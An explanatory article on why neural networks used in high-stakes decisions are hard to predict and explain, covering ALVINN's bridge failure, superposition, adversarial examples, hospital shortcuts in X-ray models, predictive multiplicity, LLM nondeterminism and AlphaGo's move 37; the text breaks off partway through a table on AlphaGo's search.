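# Black-box neural networks in high-stakes decisions, and heat maps of influential inputs as a response

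## Neural networks, black boxes and high-stakes decisions

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, which a computer sets by working through examples. Banks use neural networks to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to read medical images, and carmakers use them to steer vehicles. The engineers who build a network can print out every parameter and still be unable to predict what it will do with a new case or explain what it did with an earlier one. Such a system is commonly called a black box. One response is to score each part of the input by its influence on the output and show the scores as a coloured picture, called a heat map.

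### What a neural network computes

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small, early neural network, steered a vehicle using camera images. Pomerleau built it as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University and described the design in his thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992). The computer shrank each image to 30 by 32 pixels and gave each pixel a number between −1 (darkest) and 1 (brightest). These 960 numbers were the network's features, or inputs. In other models, a feature might be a word or an applicant's income.

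Between input and output sits a "hidden" layer of four units. Each unit multiplies every pixel by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a curve that squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. With x for the pixels, w for the weights, s for the squeezing curve and b for one further adjustable number, the value of a hidden unit is

h = s(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉₆₀x₉₆₀ + b)

Thirty output units then do the same with the four hidden values. Each output unit stands for a steering direction, from sharp left to sharp right, and its value is the score for that direction. The pattern of scores determines the steering command. In *ALVINN*, a set of lecture slides on the system, Waibel puts the number of weights at 3,994. A network that scores loan applications takes incomes and debts instead of pixels. It may have a single output, an estimated chance of default, which the bank compares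 with a cut-off. Current networks have many more layers and millions or billions of weights, but each step is still simple arithmetic.

A neural network's weights are set by training rather than by hand. To train ALVINN, a person drove while the computer paired camera images with the driver's steering. The error is the gap between the network's output and the direction the driver chose, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. The gradient of a quantity with respect to a set of numbers lists how fast the quantity would change if each number alone increased slightly. Gradient descent computes the gradient of the error with respect to the weights, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. ALVINN needed about 100 rounds of 2.5 seconds each, or some four minutes of human driving. The only criterion for adjusting the weights is the size of the error,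 regardless of whether the resulting weights make sense to a person.

### Pomerleau's bridge

Pomerleau trained one network on two miles of a four-lane divided highway and let it drive. After about four miles, the vehicle reached a bridge with concrete barriers along the edge of the road and swerved so sharply that the safety driver had to take over.

To find out why, Pomerleau drew the weights of each hidden unit as a picture, with light squares for positive weights and dark squares for negative ones. Many of the large weights were in the upper corners of the image, which showed the roadside rather than the road. The left roadside had been grass along the whole training stretch, and it appeared in the image as a dark triangle. The larger the triangle, the further left the vehicle had drifted and the more it needed to turn right. The network had learned to rely on the grass, which was missing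 on the bridge, and largely ignored the centre and bottom of the image. Pomerleau also ran the network on 180 test images. On the 32 that had a guardrail on the left side of the road, the average steering error was more than double the average for the whole set.

By his reasoning, a longer training drive would probably not have fixed this. Grass is a good guide over many miles of highway, so a network that uses it makes small errors almost everywhere and large ones on a few bridges, and its total error is still low.

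He first tried to fix the problem by adding random speckle to the training images, a standard way to stop a network from relying on accidental features of its examples. Steering got worse, because the speckle hid the thin lane markings but left the big patch of grass visible. He then added or recoloured whole patches in three out of every four presentations of an image, mostly near the upper corners and roughly the shape of a passing car or a guardrail. This worked. The weights in the corners shrank, the network came to rely on the line at the left of the lane, and its best run, which crossed the same bridge, was 21.2 miles. That run ended when the network failed again where the road changed width, a failure he had not been warned of by the diagnosis that let him fix the first.

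Pomerleau later told the story to a journalist, and that account differs from his thesis in two details. In *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, a 2016 Scientific American article, the Humvee is on city streets, and Pomerleau finds the cause by testing the software's responses to visual stimuli. In the thesis, the vehicle is on a highway, and the diagnosis is based on the network's weights. The thesis deserves more trust on these points because it appeared in February 1992, within about a year of the drives.

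### Black boxes, opacity and unpredictability

By 1992, critics were already complaining that neural networks might work but that nobody understood how. Pomerleau replied that they "are not just black boxes". Whether he was right depends on what the phrase means. A system is a black box to a person who can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. The same system can therefore be a black box to one person and not to another, and people may be unable to follow it for different reasons.

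*How the machine 'thinks'* (Jenna Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three reasons a model may be opaque. A company may keep it secret to protect it from competitors or from people who would game it. The people who want to inspect it may lack the training to read code and statistics. Or it may be too large and complicated for anyone to follow, including experts with full access. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Disclosure or a confidential audit addresses secrecy, and teaching people or hiring an expert on their behalf addresses a lack of training, but these remedies do little about complexity.

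In everyday usage, "black box" covers both models that are too complicated for a human to understand and models that are proprietary. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) uses the term in both senses. In one of its examples, Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model during the 2018 California wildfires. The public did not know the model's formula, which might have been quite simple.

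Complexity was the only obstacle to understanding ALVINN, since Pomerleau had written the program and knew how to read it. He succeeded partly because the network was tiny and partly because its weights formed a picture of a road. He noted that such pictures are more useful in driving than in other tasks. Even in driving, they could fail to reveal a fault. When he trained another network on a road without left turns, its weight diagram gave little hint that anything was wrong. The fault became clear only when he presented roads at every position and angle and recorded how strongly the network favoured the correct direction. Inspecting the weights of large networks reveals far less. According to Scientific American's 2017 article *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI*, a programmer could in theory review every parameter of such a network but would learn little, because what drives a decision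 is spread over the connections as a whole.

A network is opaque when nobody can say, in terms a person can use, why it gave the output it gave. It is unpredictable when nobody can say what it will output on a new input without running it. The two often occur together, as they did at the bridge, but either can occur alone. During the four miles before the bridge, the vehicle was opaque but predictable, since any passenger could have said that it would keep to its lane, but nobody knew that it did so by the grass. A chess program that finds a forced checkmate by trying every sequence of moves can be unpredictable without being opaque. Its opponent may have no idea which move is coming, but after the move the program can print the sequences it tried, and the opponent can check that every reply loses.

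*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that when a delivery robot fails to deliver a parcel, whether anybody could have anticipated the failure matters more than how it can be explained afterwards. Its main illustration is a set of six imaginary self-driving systems, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. One system's performance depends on how winding the road is and another's on how foggy it is, and in each case a simple curve in that one variable forecasts performance well. Two of the six show no simple pattern. A passenger would prefer a system with a pattern, and could use the pattern without knowing how the system works inside. The pattern forecasts success or failure rather than the exact output, but that is often all a user needs.

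Predictability also differs from reliability. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) ties predictability to the question "what will the system do?" and points out that a failure can be predictable. For example, a car that always fails in fog is unreliable in fog, but its owner can predict the failure and avoid driving it then.

Ordinary users may not make these distinctions. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) asked 20 crowdworkers what "understanding an AI system" meant to them, and most mentioned prediction without being prompted. The sample is very small, but it suggests that a person who asks for an explanation may actually want a prediction.

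### What makes a decision high-stakes

Machine learning was developed on problems where a mistake does little harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* lists handwriting recognition, the classification of images on the internet and online advertising. Good average performance is enough for such work, but in a high-stakes decision a single false alarm or missed case may be unacceptable. The stakes depend on how bad the harm is, whether anyone can undo it, and whether the person affected has a right to contest the decision, and these factors do not always go together.

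Vehicle control scores worst on harm and reversibility. At 50 miles per hour, as Pomerleau pointed out, a vehicle covers nearly 75 feet every second, so nobody has time to object. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist, told Scientific American that "we just don't understand" would not be an acceptable answer when an investigator or a judge later asked what happened. He thought the same ignorance was harmless in the board game Go, where a move by the program AlphaGo baffled everyone watching in 2016.

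Patients usually have time to consider a diagnosis, but they may lack the information they need to decide what to do. Andrea Vedaldi, a computer scientist at Oxford, described a hypothetical case to Scientific American. A network trained on old mammograms flags an apparently healthy woman's tissue as likely to become cancerous, based on a marker unknown to doctors. She has to decide whether to have a preventive mastectomy. That choice is already hard for women with a known genetic risk, and she would have to make it without knowing her risk factor, even if the network were very accurate.

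Credit decisions are high-stakes mostly because applicants need to be able to contest them. A refused loan causes no physical harm, and the applicant can often apply again elsewhere. But she can challenge a wrong figure for her income only if she knows that it counted against her, and in many countries the law requires banks to give reasons for refusing a loan.

High-stakes networks may not all need an explanation. Joel Dudley of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai worked on Deep Patient, a network trained on 12 years of health records from 700,000 patients to forecast diagnoses. He told Scientific American that he was less concerned about its being a black box as long as clinical trials could show that its models were safe, and that many drugs are black boxes too. The comparison is fair to the extent that the trial covers the conditions in which the network will be used. ALVINN,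 for example, would have passed a trial on any quiet stretch of that highway without a bridge or a guardrail.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that methods for explaining black boxes are likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do serious harm. She wants designers to build interpretable models instead, which are simple enough that their own workings serve as the explanation. That advice is of little help to someone already facing a network's output, and researchers have developed after-the-fact explanations for people in that position.

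### Attributions and heat maps

An attribution is a set of numbers, one per feature, for how much each feature contributed to one output. A heat map displays these numbers as colours laid over the input, and is meant to show which parts of the input drove the output. David Gunning, who managed a research programme on explainable AI at the US defence research agency DARPA, told Scientific American about a crude way to find this out. One could cut a picture of a cat into pieces, feed them to the network one at a time, and see whether the tail, the paws or something unexpected leads to the right answer. For the woman with the mammogram, a heat map would mark patches of tissue. For ALVINN, it ought to have marked the grass, and it could have done so on any ordinary image from the four miles before the bridge. Pomerleau's weight diagrams showed how the network treated images in general, whereas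 an attribution concerns a single output. In most cases a separate method computes the attribution after the network has run, so a heat map can look sensible and still misrepresent what the network computed. Even an accurate heat map mainly addresses opacity, and it reduces unpredictability only if the person looking at it can work out what the network will do with the next image.

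## Why a network's outputs are hard to predict and to explain

The owner of a neural network can read every weight and recompute any output, whether the network is as small as ALVINN or has several billion weights. The computation is a very long list of multiplications and additions. Alan Fern, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, told Scientific American that an honest explanation of a decision would trace every firing of every unit, and that the trail would be "completely uninterpretable to a human".

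A refused loan applicant wants to know which facts about her made the difference, but a record of the network's calculations does not show this. The bank cannot use that record to predict the next applicant's result either, and still has to run his figures through the network. Networks are hard to explain partly because they are large, but also because most of the numbers inside them have no labels and their effects do not simply add up. A company's accounts may have millions of entries, but an accountant can still work out why profits fell by adding up the labelled entries.

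### Meaning spread over many units

Interpreting a network would be much easier if each unit stood for one thing that a person could name. Some units do, such as those that respond to curves in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Other units are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that units with a single meaning seem to be rare in large language models, which produce text.

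Their explanation is that a network has more properties of the input to represent than it has units, so it represents them with overlapping sets of units, which they call superposition. The network computes these properties, such as the presence of a dog's snout, from raw inputs such as pixels.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a network small enough to draw. It receives five numbers, each giving the strength of one made-up property, compresses them into two numbers, and must then reconstruct the original five. When the properties were usually present, the network used one number for each of the two most important properties and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, represented as two pairs of arrows, with the arrows in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five,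 represented as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

If the pentagon's arrows have length 1 and the first points along the axis of the first of the two middle units, the five properties at full strength change that unit's value by 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. These are the cosines of the angles between the arrows and the axis. The unit has no single meaning because all five properties affect it. For example, a reading of 0.31 could mean that the first property is weakly present, or that the second or fifth is fully present.

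The arrangement works as long as the properties rarely occur together. To restore a property, the network measures how far the stored point lies along that property's arrow. If only the first property is present, the five measurements are again 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The final step sets negative values to zero, which removes the two large errors. The two values of 0.31 are false signals, or interference, which the network has to filter out or work despite. Larger networks have far more room for this, because the number of arrows that can be at nearly right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of units, n, while only n arrows can be at exact right angles.

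The demonstration is convincing for the toy network but much less so for networks in use. Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) includes experiments with 1,000 properties, also on small models. These models stored each property either almost fully or hardly at all, and stored common properties better than rare ones. Weight decay, a training setting that penalises large weights, changed the degree of superposition. If large networks behave the same way, a network that reads X-rays may not have stored a rare sign of disease at all, and inspecting its units would not reveal which sign was missing.

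Superposition mainly makes a network hard to explain, because it prevents people from reading the network unit by unit. It may also make outputs somewhat harder to predict, since properties that seldom occurred together in training will interfere with one another when they do. A heat map avoids the need to interpret units by scoring pixels or words instead, but it cannot show which property of the marked pixels the network responded to. For example, a map that marked the grass beside ALVINN's road would not show whether the network responded to the brightness of the grass or to its triangular outline.

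### Features that act together

Even if every unit were labelled, a network's outputs would be hard to explain because the effect of one input can depend on the others. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) contains a small made-up dataset that illustrates this, although it was built for another purpose. The dataset has two features, each of which is 0 or 1, and 100 cases, with 25 for each combination. The correct answer is yes when exactly one of the features is 1. Raising the first feature from 0 to 1 changes the answer from no to yes if the second feature is 0, and from yes to no if the second is 1, so we can't say how much the first feature matters by itself.

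A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the products. It cannot represent this pattern, and the best linear models get 75 of the 100 cases right. Two hidden units are enough to get all of them. Let the first hidden unit be h₁ = x₁ + x₂, and let the second be h₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1, with negative values set to zero. Then

output = h₁ − 2h₂

is 1 when exactly one feature is 1, and 0 otherwise. The hidden layer lets the network solve the problem, and it is also the reason that nobody can read off a separate contribution for each feature.

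Interactions of this kind are easy to find in trained language networks. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained copies of BERT, a language network with 340 million parameters, to score how similar two sentences are. They compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", then did the same for other professions. Replacing "woman" with "man" changed the score by an amount that varied with the profession, whereas the change would be the same for every profession if each word contributed separately. The change tended to follow the share of US workers in the profession who are women. Some copies treated "man" as a contradiction of "nurse" or "receptionist".

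Interactions between features can be necessary, as when a network that reads text has to let "not" reverse the meaning of other words. But they also make a network hard to explain and predict. Testing features one at a time does not show what they will do together, and 20 yes-or-no features form more than a million combinations. A heat map can only partly address this, because it has one number per feature. It must divide a joint effect among the features that produced it, and somebody has to choose the rule for doing so.

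### Tiny changes that flip the output

Most people would expect a network to give the same label to two photographs that look identical. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a quick recipe for producing pairs that violate this expectation. Whereas training adjusts the weights to lower the error, the recipe leaves the weights alone, computes the gradient of the error with respect to the pixels, and moves the pixels so that the error rises:

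x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient)

Here x is the original image and ε is the size of the change to each pixel. The sign function gives the direction of each pixel's change, +1 if a higher value would raise the error and −1 if a lower value would. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review of such attacks, recounts the best-known example. Goodfellow and colleagues altered a picture of a panda with ε set to 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image. The change was too small to notice, but it led GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs, to classify the picture as a gibbon. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example.

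Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small changes to an input can greatly alter a deep network's output because such networks behave too much like simple sums. Earlier researchers had attributed this to the networks' extreme nonlinearity. Suppose a unit adds up n pixel values, each multiplied by a weight, and the weights have average size m. Raising each value by ε where its weight is positive, and lowering it by ε where its weight is negative, increases the sum by εmn. This increase grows with the number of values, although no single value changes by more than ε. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so if ε is 0.007 and every weight has a size of 0.01, the sum rises by about 10.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the sum by about 0.03.

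The best evidence for their argument is that linear models fail in the same way. One that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on adversarial ones, in which each pixel was changed by up to a quarter of the range from black to white. A person can still read digits altered by that much. Elhage and colleagues later found preliminary evidence of a link between adversarial examples and superposition, and both explanations could be correct.

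Training a network on adversarial examples makes it less vulnerable to them. For one network that read handwritten digits, it reduced the error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network was still 81.4% confident on average when it got one wrong. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2% or higher. These results are from small networks of 2014 and don't show how robust current models are.

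The failure of random noise also suggests that the main danger comes from people who alter an input on purpose, since an ordinary X-ray or loan application is unlikely to contain thousands of small deviations that all push in the same direction. A hospital has less reason to fear this than a bank, whose applicants gain from a favourable score.

Adversarial examples make a model's outputs hard to predict even when its workings are fully understood. The model for 3s and 7s, for example, is known to fail because many small changes to its input add up. Goodfellow and colleagues computed the most damaging change for this model exactly and drew it as a picture, but judged that a person would not readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7. A heat map of the same quantities could therefore be perfectly accurate and still tell the viewer very little.

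### Shortcuts

The grass beside ALVINN's training road was a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to the task. Medical images contain many such patterns. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used chest X-rays from three American institutions: Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the clinical centre of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

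A network's AUC is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUC was also lower on the Mount Sinai images alone (0.805) and the NIH images alone (0.733).

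A network's score can be higher for two hospitals together than for each of them because the combined test includes pairs with one image from each hospital. Pneumonia was so much more common at Mount Sinai that a network can rank most of these pairs correctly by recognising the hospital alone. Zech and colleagues checked this with a rule that ranked patients only by hospital, which had an AUC of 0.861.

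A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. Heat maps showed that one clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left or right. The token was not necessary, however. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

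A network's ability to recognise the hospital does not prove that the pneumonia network relied on that information. For stronger evidence, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only how those cases were split between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
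|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on patients from the same two hospitals and the worse they did in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is consistent in both directions. This pattern is hard to explain unless the networks used the hospital as a clue.

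Training a network for a single hospital does not remove the risk. At Mount Sinai, pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department, and a network distinguished X-rays taken in the two places without error. The researchers found out how it did this only by looking through the images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed.

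Testing at other hospitals would expose many shortcuts, but not those that exist everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" also show a tube. A network that relies on the tube could do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

Of the causes of unpredictability, heat maps help most with shortcuts. A network's failures seem random until someone discovers the shortcut, but may then turn out to follow a simple rule, such as failing wherever there is no grass. A heat map can highlight a strip of grass or a metal token, but it is much less useful for reversed colours or traces of image compression, which affect the whole picture.

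### Equally accurate networks that disagree

In the experiment on hospitals, the shortcut improved the score, so training favoured networks that used it. Sometimes several patterns fit the training data equally well, and nothing in the training procedure favours one over another. D'Amour and colleagues call such a procedure underspecified. Which pattern the network learns then depends on details that nobody considers important, such as the random seed, a number that determines the network's initial weights.

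To measure the effect, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image network, that differed only in the seed. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had learned from many more images. They tested the copies on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and on ObjectNet, which shows similar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Network and test | Average accuracy | Images on which two copies disagree |
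|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.9% | 16.0% |
| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 25.9% | 50.9% |
| BiT, ImageNet | 86.2% | 6.4% |
| BiT, ObjectNet | 52.0% | 25.3% |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies on ImageNet typically varied by only a tenth of a percentage point, but two copies gave different labels to about one image in six. A developer who compared only their accuracy would have missed this disagreement.

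Two networks can disagree about an image only if at least one of them is wrong, so the share of images on which they disagree cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Marx and colleagues prove a bound of this kind. This bound helps to explain why BiT's copies disagree less, and why disagreement is so high on ObjectNet, where both networks make many mistakes. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) finds a similar pattern in medicine. Models with statistically indistinguishable performance made conflicting predictions for the same patient, and higher-capacity models conflicted less because they were more accurate. More accurate networks should therefore disagree less, though disagreement will persist in any task where errors are common.

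Average accuracy can also hide differences that appear only in new conditions. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease. On images from the types of camera used in training, two of the copies' risk estimates matched the true rates of disease about equally well. On images from a new type of camera, their estimates differed markedly. A hospital that bought such a camera could not have told from the original test results which copy it had.

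Another of their examples was a network that forecasts acute kidney injury, trained on the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant, which should have little effect on a network that has learned about kidneys. The changes reversed decisions in two copies of the network that differed only in the random seed, mostly at different points in different patients' records. In a preliminary test, a network trained without the time stamps was just as accurate, so the developers could have prevented the reliance on hospital routine without losing accuracy.

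Models of nearly equal accuracy can make conflicting predictions about the same person, which Marx and colleagues call predictive multiplicity. They measure it by discrepancy, the largest share of people whose prediction would change if the developer switched to a single competing model, and ambiguity, the share whose prediction would change under at least one competing model. In their made-up dataset of 100 cases, four linear models each get 75 cases right. Any two models disagree on 50 cases, and all four never agree on a case, so discrepancy is 50% and ambiguity is 100%.

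They also computed both measures for real data on criminal defendants from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Among models at most 1% less accurate than the best one, discrepancy was over 17% and ambiguity was 44%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 16.0% for ResNet-50, because Marx and colleagues searched for the competing models that disagreed most with the best one, while D'Amour and colleagues averaged over copies that differed by chance.

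The models in the COMPAS study were linear, so a person could read them. This complicates Rudin's advice to replace black boxes with interpretable models, because a defendant could learn exactly which facts counted against him and still not know why the court used this model rather than an equally good one that would have rated him low-risk. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) have since proposed a remedy in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*. They correct mislabelled cases and local biases that make good models disagree, reconcile the remaining conflicts in pairs, and then build one interpretable model from the result. This gives everyone a consistent answer, but it cannot add information that is missing from the data.

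Another response is to disclose the disagreement. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel (2026) proposes a conflict ratio that measures how much competing models disagree about each person. She suggests that developers share it with the organisations that use their systems, so that a bank, for example, could judge whether the output for a particular applicant is reliable enough to act on. This seems more useful to the applicant than average accuracy, which is the same for everybody.

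Because of multiplicity, nobody can predict from a network's training data, design and accuracy how it will treat a particular person. Multiplicity also makes decisions harder to explain, because part of the reason a person was refused may be a random number that the developer chose without thinking. A heat map of one network cannot reveal this. Comparing maps of many equally good networks could, but somebody would have to train those networks. Marx and colleagues warn that competing loan models might give an applicant contradictory explanations.

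### Different answers from the same network

Even a single trained network may give different outputs for the same input. With language models, some of this variation is deliberate. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same question should produce the same answer.

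A language model often gives different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes 1,000 runs of the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B, an openly available language model. The runs produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight gave it as "New York City".

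The underlying cause is rounding. A computer stores most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of addition. If it adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, the result is 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, the result is 0.1. He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and obtained 102 different totals.

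The order of addition depends on how many requests the server handles together. When there are many, each processor core can complete whole sums by itself, but when there are few, some cores would be idle, so the software may divide a sum among several cores and add the partial results. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is, which the user cannot know. A common explanation for the change of order is that a graphics processor does many calculations at once and combines them in whatever order they finish. He found that this does not explain the varying answers, since repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a processor gave exactly the same result every time.

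He then replaced the relevant parts of the software with versions that always add numbers in the same order, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This makes the system slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of 34.35% for its own software.

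How much a rounding error matters depends on the task. In a credit model that returns one score, it could change the decision only for an applicant almost exactly at the cut-off. A language model uses each token it produces as input for the next, so one different token can change everything that follows. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number and version of the processors also affect the answers. The effect is especially strong in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and it can change their accuracy.

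With the other causes, running the network is the only reliable way to find out what it will do. Here even that may fail, because an investigator who repeats a disputed request may get a different answer. Heat maps cannot explain the difference, because it comes from the server and the input is the same each time. The cause is well understood, and an organisation that needs reproducible decisions can remove it if it accepts slower software.

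## AlphaGo's move 37: what was unexplained and what was not

The best-known example of a machine decision that nobody could explain comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016, Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, played five games in Seoul against AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind. AlphaGo won four, including the second game, on 10 March, playing black.

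Move 37 of that game was a black stone at P10, on the fifth line from the right-hand edge. It was diagonally next to a white stone that Lee had just placed on the fourth line, at Q11. Go players call this a shoulder hit, a common way to press a stone towards the edge. They normally play it closer to the edge, because a fifth-line stone leaves the opponent a lot of territory between it and the edge. *Move 37*, by the web author letranconghung, puts the stone at K10, the centre of the board, but the game record has P10.

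Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank who was commenting live in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, apparently thinking there had been a mistake. He told the American Go E-Journal the next day that the move had surprised him. Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost to an earlier version of AlphaGo five months before, also found it odd at first. "It's not a human move," he told Wired, as quoted in The Loop's *The sadness and beauty of watching Google’s AI play Go* (2016), and he then kept calling it beautiful. Lee thought for 15 minutes before replying, according to Bailey's *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017), and he resigned after move 211.

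Contrasting Go with a car crash, Alan Winfield told Scientific American in 2017 that one move in Go remained a mystery: "We still can't explain it." The article does not give the move's number, but he almost certainly meant move 37. Whether he was right depends on what counts as an explanation. AlphaGo's designers knew exactly how the program selected its moves, and they could look up the numbers behind any selection.

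### How AlphaGo selected a move

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that beat Fan Hui. The version that beat Lee had the same general design but better networks, a better search and faster hardware, so its exact settings may have differed.

A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no computer can try every sequence. AlphaGo used two neural networks to reduce the search. A policy network picked out the moves worth examining, and a value network estimated who was winning without playing the game to the end.

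The policy network learned to predict human moves from 28.4 million positions in games between strong amateurs. On positions it had not seen before, its first choice matched the human's move 57% of the time. It estimates the probability that a person would play each legal move, which reflects the move's quality only to the extent that good players tend to play good moves.

The value network rates a position with a single number, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. When DeepMind trained it on complete human games, it memorised their results and did badly on new ones. So the researchers took a copy of the policy network, improved it by having it play against earlier versions of itself, and then had it play about 30 million more games. They trained the value network on one position from each game, labelled with the eventual winner but with no explanation of why the position was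 good.

AlphaGo also used rollouts, in which a much simpler and faster policy plays both sides from a given position to the end of the game. This policy predicts human moves correctly only 24.2% of the time, but it takes 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network. The result of one such game gives little information about the position, but the average over thousands of them is informative.

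A tree search combined these parts. The tree starts from the position on the board and branches into possible moves, replies and further moves. In each simulation, the program walks down the tree, and at every position it takes the move with the highest value of

Q + u

Here Q is the average result of all earlier simulations that went through the move. The bonus u is larger for moves that the policy network considers likely and smaller for moves that the search has already tried often. Eventually, the walk comes to the edge of the tree, at a position called a leaf, which the program evaluates as

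V = (1 − λ)v + λz

where v is the value network's estimate, z is the result of one rollout (+1 or −1), and λ sets the balance between them. DeepMind set λ to 0.5. If the value network gives 0.3 and the rollout ends in a win, V is 0.65, and if the rollout ends in a loss, V is −0.35. The program then updates the averages of all the moves along the path and starts the next simulation.

When its time is up, AlphaGo plays the move that the simulations visited most often. This is safer than playing the move with the highest average value (Q), because a move tried only twice can have a high average by luck. If the most visited move doesn't also have the highest Q, the version used in matches searches for longer.

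### One in ten thousand

After the game, a DeepMind programmer "dug into the files", as Redmond put it, and found that AlphaGo had given move 37 a probability of about one in ten thousand. The move was on the edge of AlphaGo's search, but became its first choice after it analysed what might follow. David Silver, who led the project, described the figure as the chance that a human would play the move, and a quotation on Google Arts & Culture uses it the same way. Some retellings instead treat it as the chance that AlphaGo would play the move, but Silver's reading is the one that fits the program, because the policy network was trained to predict human moves.

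A move that unlikely can still win because of the exact form of the bonus. In the body of their paper, Silver and colleagues give a shortened version, in which the bonus is proportional to a move's prior probability and shrinks each time the search tries the move. The full version, in the Methods section, has another factor:

u = c × P × √N / (1 + n)

P is the prior probability, n is the number of times the search has tried this move, N is the number of times it has tried any move in the position, and c is a constant, which DeepMind set to 5. The √N term makes the bonus of an untried move grow as the search tries other moves.

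As an invented example, suppose a move has a prior of 1/10,000 and the search has not yet tried it, so its Q counts as 0. All simulations so far have gone to another move with a prior of 0.5 and a steady Q of 0.10, which corresponds to a 55% chance of winning.

| Simulations so far | Untried move, Q + u | Rival, Q + u |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.348 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.179 |
| 10,000 | 0.050 | 0.125 |
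| 50,000 | 0.112 | 0.111 |

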